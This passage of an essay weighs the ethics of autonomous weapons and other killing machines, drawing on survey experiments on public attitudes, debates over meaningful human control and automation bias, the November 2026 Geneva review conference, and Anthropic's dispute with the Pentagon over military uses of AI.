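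One possible objection to the woman's arrangement is that nobody can waive human dignity. France's highest administrative court reasoned roughly this way in 1995, when it allowed a mayor to ban dwarf-throwing although the man being thrown wanted to keep his job. We would still need to know why a machine would violate dignity when a doctor would not.

Her case still raises serious worries about whether she consents and who would answer for a mistake. When the time comes she may seem content, or push the needle away, and somebody has to decide whether her earlier request still stands. A doctor could refuse to go on, but a doctor who acted on the same request would face the same worries. Consent that clearly still stands therefore seems to remove most of the objection to being killed by a machine as such.

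### Which features matter

Four features explain most of the differences between these cases.

| Machine | Is harming someone its means? | Does it select a person? | Has that person agreed? | Is a less harmful act available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes, though the law of war often doesn't require it |
| Autonomous police robot | Yes, when it shoots | Yes | No | Usually, and the law requires it |
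| Armed guard robot | Yes, when it shoots | Yes | No | Nearly always, if only property is at stake |
| Driverless car | No | No, unless its makers sort victims | Only passengers, and only to the risk | Usually, by braking |
| Machine for assisted death | Yes | The patient selects herself | Yes | Perhaps, but she has declined it |

Intent to kill and selection of who dies together distinguish the weapon from the car. They don't make a killing wrong by themselves, since both are also present in the assisted death, where consent changes the moral judgment. A police robot needs a stronger justification than a weapon does because a less harmful act is available.

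Making a machine more intelligent doesn't change the first feature as long as people set its goals. The machine selects people more accurately, but it still selects them. It can ask for consent and may notice hesitation that a tired doctor would miss, but it cannot consent for anyone.

Intelligence changes the last feature most. A simple police robot facing a man who is holding a hostage at knifepoint may only be able to shoot him or let him stab her. A more intelligent one might distract him, talk him into letting her go, or catch his wrist. Once it can do any of these reliably, the police can no longer claim that shooting him was the last resort.

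## How people judge killing by machines

San Francisco's supervisors withdrew permission for police to kill with robots after a public outcry, even though officers would have controlled the robots. Campaigners say the public also rejects autonomous weapons, and most polls support that claim. But when people are asked only whether they oppose the weapons, their answers don't show whether they object because they expect mistakes or would object even to a machine that made none. In a few experiments, researchers test this by telling people how often the machine errs.

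### What the polls find

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans. Fifty-five percent opposed autonomous weapons, nearly 40% of them strongly, and 53% supported the new campaign for a ban, according to openDemocracy's *How Scared Are People of Killer Robots and Why Does It Matter*. Carpenter's *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) reports that military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed than the general public, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed. A sample this size can include only a few active-duty troops, so this is weak evidence about what soldiers think.

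The largest poll covered 18,795 people in 26 countries in December 2018. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Ipsos) found 61% against the weapons and 22% in favour. Half of Indians supported them, and Israelis split evenly. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid for the poll (Human Rights Watch, 2019). Two-thirds of the opponents said the weapons would "cross a moral line", and more than half said they would be unaccountable, according to Amnesty International. Some people may have given the first answer because they think machines can't recognise civilians, although it sounds like an objection that better machines could not meet.

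Respondents in the newest survey seem more permissive. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating was below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain (3.89).

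The survey questions differed, so the results don't show that opposition has softened since 2018. Ipsos asked about weapons that select and attack targets in war, while Jungherr and his co-authors described a "defense system" that destroys "enemy units". Someone might approve of a machine that stops tanks at the border and still oppose one that hunts for people in a town.

Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether respondents objected on principle, for example whether they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Those who objected were less supportive of the fully autonomous system. But believing that AI benefits society predicted support for the system about four times as strongly as objecting on principle predicted rejection of it. Many people may therefore be judging the weapon partly by what they think of AI in general.

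*Adopting AI* (2023) cites a 2018 poll in which 30% of respondents supported developing AI for warfare, rising to 45% if adversaries were developing it. The 15-point increase probably reflects fear of falling behind, since an adversary's weapons don't make one's own machines any better at telling soldiers from civilians.

### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

In 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz published an early experiment on what changes people's minds. He asked some Americans a question much like Carpenter's, and 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. He told others to assume that the weapons would protect American troops or would work better than the alternatives, and opposition was weaker among them.

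Carpenter replied in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz had tested only assumptions that favour the weapons, and that opposition might have grown if he had described robots that went haywire or slaughtered civilians. Horowitz answered in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that a plain question about autonomous weapons mixes people's views on autonomy with their views on weapons in general. A pacifist, for example, will oppose a drone whether it is autonomous or has a human pilot.

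An experiment can avoid this problem by making people choose between the two drones. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka did this with 999 Americans in June 2022 for their paper *Algorithmic Aversion?*. Participants read about a UN-backed operation against the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a remote-controlled drone, whose pilot picks the target, or an autonomous one. The researchers told different groups different things about how often each drone mistakes civilians for insurgents.

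| What participants read about the risk to civilians | Share who preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Both drones carry the same risk | About 13% |
| The autonomous drone carries a somewhat lower risk | About 60% |
| The autonomous drone carries a much lower risk | About 65% |

(The last three shares are approximate conversions of the odds ratios in the article.)

Most people in this experiment preferred the machine once they read that it made fewer mistakes. About a third did not, even when its advantage was large. Some may have objected on principle, and others may not have believed what they read. The difference between the last two rows is small and could be due to chance, so the experiment does not clearly show that further gains in accuracy would persuade the rest.

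When the risks were equal, about 87% of participants preferred the human pilot. They had to pick one drone, so even a very slight preference would have decided their answer, and the figure doesn't show how strongly they objected to machines. For roughly half of them, a modest gain in accuracy outweighed that preference. In effect, they treated the machine's role as a fairly weak pro tanto reason against the strike.

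Americans may not be typical, and Boko Haram is an unusually hated enemy. For *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, with either a terrorist group or an aggressive state as the enemy. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, and that the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall.

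### What people still object to

People tend to assume that machines are more likely than human pilots to hit the wrong target. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka gave 300 other Americans the same story without any risk figures. These participants put the chance of hitting the wrong target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. This assumption explains part of the aversion to autonomous drones, but people who thought the risks were equal still tended to choose the human pilot. Some participants in the main experiment gave reasons unrelated to accuracy. One wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands", and another that computers lack compassion.

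The experiment offers little evidence that worries about responsibility drive people's choices. Telling one group that the risks were equal and that officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians did not make that group more willing to choose the autonomous drone. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, but those who thought so were no less likely to choose it.

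Dignity explains people's judgments slightly better. A month after the main experiment, 836 of the participants answered questions about dignity, and those who cared more about it were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. However, one of the questions was whether "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans", which is close to asking whether they oppose autonomous weapons. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two drones, although 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing. Many people seem to feel that killing by machine is wrong without thinking of it as a violation of dignity.

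The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered another explanation in 2018. In a series of studies, people disliked machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. The dislike persisted even when the decisions turned out well. This need not conflict with the drone experiment, because one good outcome is little evidence that a machine is more reliable than a person. Describing the machine as more expert, or as more able to feel, made people somewhat more accepting. If Bigman and Gray are right, people would object less to a more intelligent machine because they would credit it with thought, but they might still see it as unfeeling.

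People also judge machines differently after the decision. Bertram Malle and colleagues (2019) described a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI choosing whether to bomb a terrorist compound, which might kill a child, or call off the strike, which might allow a terrorist attack. Many participants refused to judge a machine morally. Among the rest, more than 80% thought the strike should go ahead, whoever was deciding. But they blamed the pilot less for launching the strike than for cancelling it, while the choice made less difference to how much they blamed the machines. They may have seen the pilot as part of a chain of command that had approved the strike, and the machine as acting more on its own.

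People are also averse to some non-robotic weapons, even when these perform as well as the alternatives. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 Americans in January 2023 to compare military strikes that differed in weapon, effectiveness and expected civilian deaths. Expected deaths affected their choices most, but people often preferred a strike with a weapon they found acceptable to a less deadly strike with, for example, chemical weapons. The study did not include autonomous weapons. In the drone experiment, most people accepted the autonomous drone once it was somewhat safer for civilians, so their aversion to it is probably weaker than a taboo like the one against chemical weapons.

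A firm moral conviction about these weapons can also depend on how well they perform. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) used two large American surveys to distinguish how strongly people moralise the issue from whether they care about the weapon itself or its results. Moral conviction was common, but some attitudes depended on results, especially on whether the weapon protected civilians. Someone convinced that armies must do whatever spares the most civilians may strongly oppose today's machines and, for the same reason, demand better ones.

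### The public conscience

Public opinion may matter in law because of the Martens clause, which first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899 and has since entered many treaties on war. Under the clause, established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect civilians and combatants in cases no treaty covers. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so *Heed the Call*, by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, argues that states should ban them to comply with the clause.

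Lawyers disagree about what the clause does. In a post for the ICRC (2017), Sparrow describes three readings. On the narrow reading, which powerful states tend to prefer, it is only a reminder that customary law still binds governments. On the moderate reading, it helps to interpret existing treaties. On the broad reading, popular with human rights organisations, the public conscience is itself a source of law and could forbid a weapon that no treaty mentions. The campaign's argument is strongest on this broad reading.

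Polls are a poor way to find out what the public conscience requires. Sparrow points out that the relevant public is the whole world, most people know little about the weapons, answers change with the wording of the question, and opinion can shift quickly. A law based on polls might forbid a weapon one year and permit it the next.

Carpenter thinks researchers can still learn something by asking neutral questions and letting people explain their answers. When she did, most supporters of autonomous weapons wanted to protect their own forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles. She argues that conscience restrains people from simply pursuing their interests, so the fact that some people drop their objections when a researcher tells them the weapon is useful proves little.

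This reply works well against an experiment that promises to save American troops, but less well against the drone experiment, where the autonomous drone's advantage was that it would hit fewer civilians by mistake. The pilot of the other drone was in no danger, so people who switched gained no safety for their own side and may have been following their consciences.

Sparrow proposes using "the public conscience" as the standard, meaning the conclusion that people of many backgrounds would reach by giving one another reasons in open debate. He distinguishes this from "the conscience of the public", which is the sum of people's opinions. His standard is more stable and harder to manipulate, but campaigners can't meet it with a poll. They have to win the argument about responsibility, dignity or civilian deaths, and Sparrow doesn't claim to have shown that the public conscience already forbids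 the weapons.

### Respect for what people feel

Popular feeling might matter morally even if it has no legal force. If most people regard being killed by a robot as degrading, an army that sends one anyway seems to treat their feelings as unimportant. Sparrow similarly appeals to popular feeling when he argues that people see the weapon as an expression of contempt. On this view, a widespread attitude can give us a reason to act even if nobody can justify the attitude with a further argument.

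Everyday cases support the idea up to a point. If villagers ask foreign soldiers to take off their boots before entering a shrine, the soldiers should do so even if they think the custom is groundless, because it takes little effort and ignoring the custom would insult the villagers. But if a child is bleeding inside, a medic should run in with her boots on. Respect for the custom still gives her a reason to take them off, but the child's life easily outweighs it.

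The same seems true of autonomous weapons. If an autonomous drone and a piloted one were equally likely to spare civilians, public revulsion at the autonomous one would be a fair reason to choose the piloted one. But the revulsion of people far away is a weak reason to choose the piloted drone if it would kill a family that the autonomous one would spare.

Jenkins and Purves also doubt that feelings should count when there is no sound moral reason behind them. That standard is too strict in the case of the boots, but some attitudes deserve little weight. If the villagers said it was degrading to be protected by female soldiers, for example, an army would have no duty to replace the women.

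Most of these experiments surveyed people in rich or powerful countries, and none surveyed people living near a Boko Haram camp. One scholar, Brian Williams, argues that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas prefer drone strikes on militants to operations by the Pakistani army, which do far more damage. Sparrow replies that this is hardly free consent, since these civilians face a threat either way. He is right that their preference doesn't entitle anyone to attack them. But if an attack is going to happen, their views on how it happens should count for more than the views of someone answering a survey in Ohio.

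The experiments suggest that many people would prefer the machines if they became clearly better at sparing civilians, so respecting public attitudes could also come to mean favouring the machines. But neither today's polls, which favour the objectors, nor a later change of opinion would prove who is right.

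## What human control requires and where current rules draw the line

Most people in the drone experiments preferred a human-piloted drone to an autonomous one when both were equally accurate. A common proposal comes close to this preference by having software find the targets and an officer approve each attack. Whether this answers the objections to autonomous weapons depends on what the officer does before approving an attack.

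### An officer and a red box

Suppose software draws a red box around a pickup truck and labels the men in it a mortar crew. An officer enlarges the picture, sees that the tube in the back is a drainpipe, and rejects the attack. If the men had been shelling her side's troops with a mortar, she would have approved it. Her involvement answers several objections to letting machines kill. She can correct the software's mistakes, and when she approves an attack, she has a reason for killing those particular people and can explain her decision to their families.

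Another officer approves the attack only because the box is red, which means the software recommends it. He has given the men's lives no more thought than the programmers did. A court could still try him, so his approval gives the army someone to blame, but it adds no thought to the decision to kill.

Even careful human approval does not answer every objection. It would not make a government more reluctant to go to war when its own soldiers are safe, and armies may abandon it if they fear being slower than their rivals.

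### When control is meaningful

In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate. It means that a human's involvement is informed and effective enough for the decision to count as their own.

Stanislav Petrov had that kind of control on the night of 26 September 1983. He was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. He had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, but he knew that the satellite system was new and that ground radar showed nothing, and he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. He reported a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

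Petrov could check the computers because some of his information didn't come from them. An officer who sees only a red box and a label has nothing to check the label against. Petrov also had just enough time to think, and he was able to disagree. Many officers have the right to reject a recommendation but good reasons not to. If an officer has to write a report each time she rejects a target but not when she approves one, she will approve more of them.

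The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven added two conditions in 2018. The first is that the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. Suppose a commander sends drones to stop ammunition reaching the enemy's guns, and an hour later a ceasefire removes her reason for the attack. If the drones fly on because the enemy has jammed their radios, they are no longer under her control in this sense, even though they are following her orders exactly. A time limit on the mission would have helped her keep control.

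The second condition is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for what it does. An operator who knows only which buttons to press doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a general who knows the system only from the manufacturer's brochure.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. A ship's crew may have meaningful control over an automatic gun if they know what it fires at, switch it on only when they expect missiles, and keep friendly aircraft away. A drone operator who approves each attack may still lack meaningful control if they have only two seconds to press the button.

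A more intelligent weapon might meet the first condition better. It could detect soldiers on both sides climbing out of their trenches to shake hands and infer that the war had stopped. But the more varied the situations it can handle, the harder it is to predict how it will behave in all of them, which makes the second condition harder to meet.

### How approval becomes empty

In 2024 Joey Temple, a US Army targeting officer, told Bloomberg that with AI software he could sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the average time for each target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Forty-five seconds may be enough for a meaningful approval if other people have watched the target for a week, but an approval that quick can add little if nobody else has checked.

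In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 described a worse case, citing six Israeli intelligence officers. They said a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man. The sources said the army knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time. At those rates, one person could approve the entire list in a little over 200 hours, and about 3,700 people on it would be there by mistake.

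The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently. If the officers' account is right, a human approved every one of these targets, which would have satisfied a rule that required only human approval.

People also trust machines too much when nobody is hurrying them, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka and her colleagues had students watch gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and they knew the gauges were accurate.

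Students have less practice than officers and less at stake. In a later study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from an AI or a human analyst. People with almost no experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, but overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Training may therefore help, but a short course could do more harm than good.

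More accurate software makes careful human review harder to sustain. Suppose, using invented figures, that software makes one wrong recommendation in 1,000 and an officer reviews 100 a day. She will see an error about once every ten days. After days of correct recommendations, she would need unusual discipline to study the next one as if it might be wrong.

Her mistakes also start to matter. Suppose she catches half of the software's errors and wrongly rejects 2% of its correct recommendations. In 2,000 recommendations, she will reject about 40 lawful targets and, on average, one unlawful target. An army might accept that because a wrong rejection spares someone it was allowed to kill, while a wrong approval may kill civilians. But her superiors will mostly see her letting enemies get away, and they may tell her to trust the software more.

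Armies could measure whether officers' approval of targets is working. Airport X-ray machines sometimes show screeners pictures of weapons that aren't in the bag, to keep them alert and to measure how many they miss. An army could likewise add false targets to the list, with no weapon assigned to them, and count how many its officers reject. If the officers approve most of the false targets, the army should stop calling their approval a safeguard.

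### If the right thing happens anyway

MacIntosh, whose standard is "moral control", would ask why a human must be involved as long as the right thing happens. If the officer approves more wrongful attacks than the software would make by itself, requiring that approval leads to more deaths.

He is right that not every form of human involvement is valuable. Suppose an automatic system protects a hospital from rockets, and a rule requires a person to approve each interception. Few people would want to keep the rule if patients would die whenever she was too slow.

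Moral control is harder to use as a rule for weapons that kill people, because a commander has to decide whether to send the machine before she knows whether the right thing will happen. She can check whether somebody tested the weapon in similar conditions, how large an area it will search and whether she can call it back. Those are all forms of human control, so an army would need a good deal of human control to achieve moral control.

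People also disagree about what the right thing is. The machine that learned its ethics from slave-trading shipowners would have passed every test they set. Once an army has handed its decisions to such a machine, somebody must still be able to notice that its standards are wrong and change them. MacIntosh could accept this, since correcting the machine makes the right outcome more likely. But then people have to keep making some of these judgments themselves, or they will lose the ability to tell when the machine is wrong.

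If a human and a machine would kill exactly the same people, moral control gives no reason to prefer the human. Someone who thinks a person must be responsible for each death will disagree, and no improvement in the machine will bring the two sides closer. In practice, though, they disagree less than it seems, because both have reason to demand tested weapons, limited missions and commanders who understand them.

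### What each side objects to

The current positions of governments and campaigners rest on different objections, and only some of these would lapse if the machines improved.

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricts the rest. The first ban would cover weapons whose effects their users can't adequately predict. This objection would no longer apply if the weapons became predictable enough, but greater intelligence might not make them so. A weaker player can't foresee a strong chess program's moves, though she can be almost sure that it will beat her. Similarly, a commander needs to know whom a drone might kill, but not each turn it will take. A more intelligent weapon would meet the ICRC's objection only if its results became more predictable even as its methods became less so, which is harder when an enemy is trying to fool it.

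The second ban would cover weapons that target people. The ICRC defends it partly because such weapons endanger civilians and soldiers who are hors de combat, and partly because it objects on ethical grounds to machines deciding over life and death. Better recognition would reduce the danger but would not affect the ethical objection.

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, relies more on objections of the second kind. On the website where it published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, it says it opposes "digital dehumanisation", in which technology reduces the value of human beings. In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the UN talks, it also welcomed wording that people can't transfer responsibility to machines. The coalition warns about mistakes too, but its case for a ban doesn't depend on them, because a weapon that never hit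 a civilian would still process its targets as data.

The United States allows autonomous weapons. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require anyone to approve each attack. Designers must show through realistic tests that the weapon works as intended, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent case.

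Most of these requirements become easier to meet as machines improve. "Appropriate" is also a flexible word, so if a weapon proves very reliable, officials might decide that a single order at the start of a campaign is the appropriate amount of human judgment.

The American government opposes a binding treaty. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, it argued that states could put a non-binding document into effect immediately and revise it as technology changed, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). The government also argued that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

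Russia goes further. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that his government saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). He agreed that human control was important for complying with the law, but said each state should decide what form it takes. Such a rule would let a government count almost anything as control, including a two-second approval.

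The states that want a treaty raise different objections. At the same meeting, Austria's delegate said that humans must always remain in control, a requirement that would apply to any machine. He also complained that without common rules each country would interpret the law differently, which is a problem even for governments that favor the weapons. Panama's delegate regretted that ethical considerations had been dropped from the agreed text. Reaching Critical Will reports that in earlier consultations one delegation wanted to ban both unpredictable systems and those that don't allow meaningful human control.

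| Who | Main objection or concern | Would it lapse with better machines? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC, on unpredictable weapons | Users can't foresee whom the weapon will harm | Yes, if its results became predictable |
| ICRC, on weapons that target people | Danger to protected people, and machines deciding over life and death | The first part could, the second would not |
| Stop Killer Robots | Machines reduce people to data and can't bear responsibility | Mostly not |
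| States seeking a treaty | Loss of human control, unclear law and danger to civilians | Partly |
| United States | Weapons that fail, or that don't do what commanders intend | Yes |
| Russia | None that existing law doesn't already cover | There is nothing to lapse |

Two governments can therefore support the same ban on weapons that target people for different reasons, and later disagree about whether to keep it. If machines become much better at recognising surrender, a government that was worried about wounded soldiers may want to relax the ban, while one that was worried about dehumanisation will want to keep it.

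### What the Geneva conference decided

States debated these positions in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 member states, which add separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. A protocol adopted in 1995 banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in war. Each protocol binds only the states that join it, and 111 had joined the one on lasers by May 2026.

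Support for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025, 42 countries said that a draft text by the convention's group of government experts was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Jurist reports that during the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the conference decides by consensus, so one state can block a decision.

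Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. The adopted text follows neither proposal. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the expert group is to draft an instrument explaining how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should put that law into practice. The group will meet for ten days a year, and its 2028 report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

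The decision uses the word "elaborate", which some countries settled for after objecting to "negotiate", the conference's president, Julien Thöni, said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). A mandate to negotiate a protocol would have committed states to aim for binding rules. Without that commitment, the experts may spend two years on a text and then find that one government will accept it only as advice.

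The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are reasonable. The experts previously had only to collect elements for a possible instrument, and now they have to write one. But the states had already talked for more than a decade, and the conference was so divided that it couldn't adopt its own agenda.

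It did endorse the elements the experts had agreed on in September. These include keeping the weapons under responsible human command, limiting the types of target and the area and duration of a mission, making it possible to stop a weapon where feasible, and guarding against automation bias. The ICRC complained that the elements mostly restate general principles and contain neither of the bans it wants, although the ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

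The agreed description of an autonomous weapon also has a loophole. It excludes weapons for which the person planning or carrying out an attack determines the specific target and the timing. That makes sense for a missile, but if software picks a target and an officer approves it after two seconds, her government could argue that she determined the target, so the rules don't apply. A government might then add a hurried approval step to a weapon just to avoid the rules. To prevent this, the drafters would have to define what a person must know and do before a decision counts as hers.

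One of the elements is that people can't transfer responsibility to a machine. All the states, including Russia and the United States, accepted this, and they made no exception for a machine that understood what it was doing, so the principle would still apply however much the machines improved. The people who sent such a machine would have to answer for its actions, even if a philosopher thought the machine could deserve blame.

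Governments can also act outside the convention. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's members to move on to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The Assembly can't impose a treaty, but willing states could write one elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could include real prohibitions, but it would leave out several of the armies most likely to use the weapons. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving them out of the convention, because it thinks rival forums would deepen the divisions. Some governments also appeal to the Martens clause, but lawyers disagree about its force, so it is a poor substitute for a written rule.

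### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic made the best-known refusal to supply AI for autonomous weapons, but it didn't rule such weapons out. In a statement on 26 February 2026, its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that current AI systems were unreliable, that the necessary oversight and guardrails didn't yet exist, and that without proper oversight the weapons couldn't be trusted to show the critical judgment of trained soldiers. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

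This objection to the weapons would weaken as AI improved, and the company was offering to help remove it. Amodei's other refusal, over mass surveillance of Americans, rested on an objection that better AI would strengthen. He argued that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and that powerful AI made it more dangerous by assembling scattered data into a complete picture of anyone's life.

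Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, defended its demand to use AI for any lawful purpose. He said the Pentagon did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. His objection to company control has some merit, because voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company, and an army can't easily plan around a supplier that may object to a mission. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

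But a supplier that thinks its product will fail has a reason to say so, whoever makes the final decision. A parachute maker may refuse to sell its parachutes for jumps from untested heights, even if such jumps are lawful. A buyer's promise to use the parachute lawfully wouldn't address the maker's worry that it might fail.

According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force the company to drop its limits. He said the threats contradict each other, because the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that its model is essential. The Pentagon then applied the label, and Anthropic sued. The lawsuits were about how the government may treat a supplier, so they could not settle whether the weapons were reliable enough.

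The two sides were closer on that question than their quarrel suggests. The Pentagon's directive requires realistic tests before anyone uses an autonomous weapon, and Amodei demanded reliability and oversight. They disagreed about who should judge when a weapon had met the standard. Amodei's statement named no error rate he would accept, so the company and the Pentagon could look at the same test results and still disagree about whether the weapon was ready.
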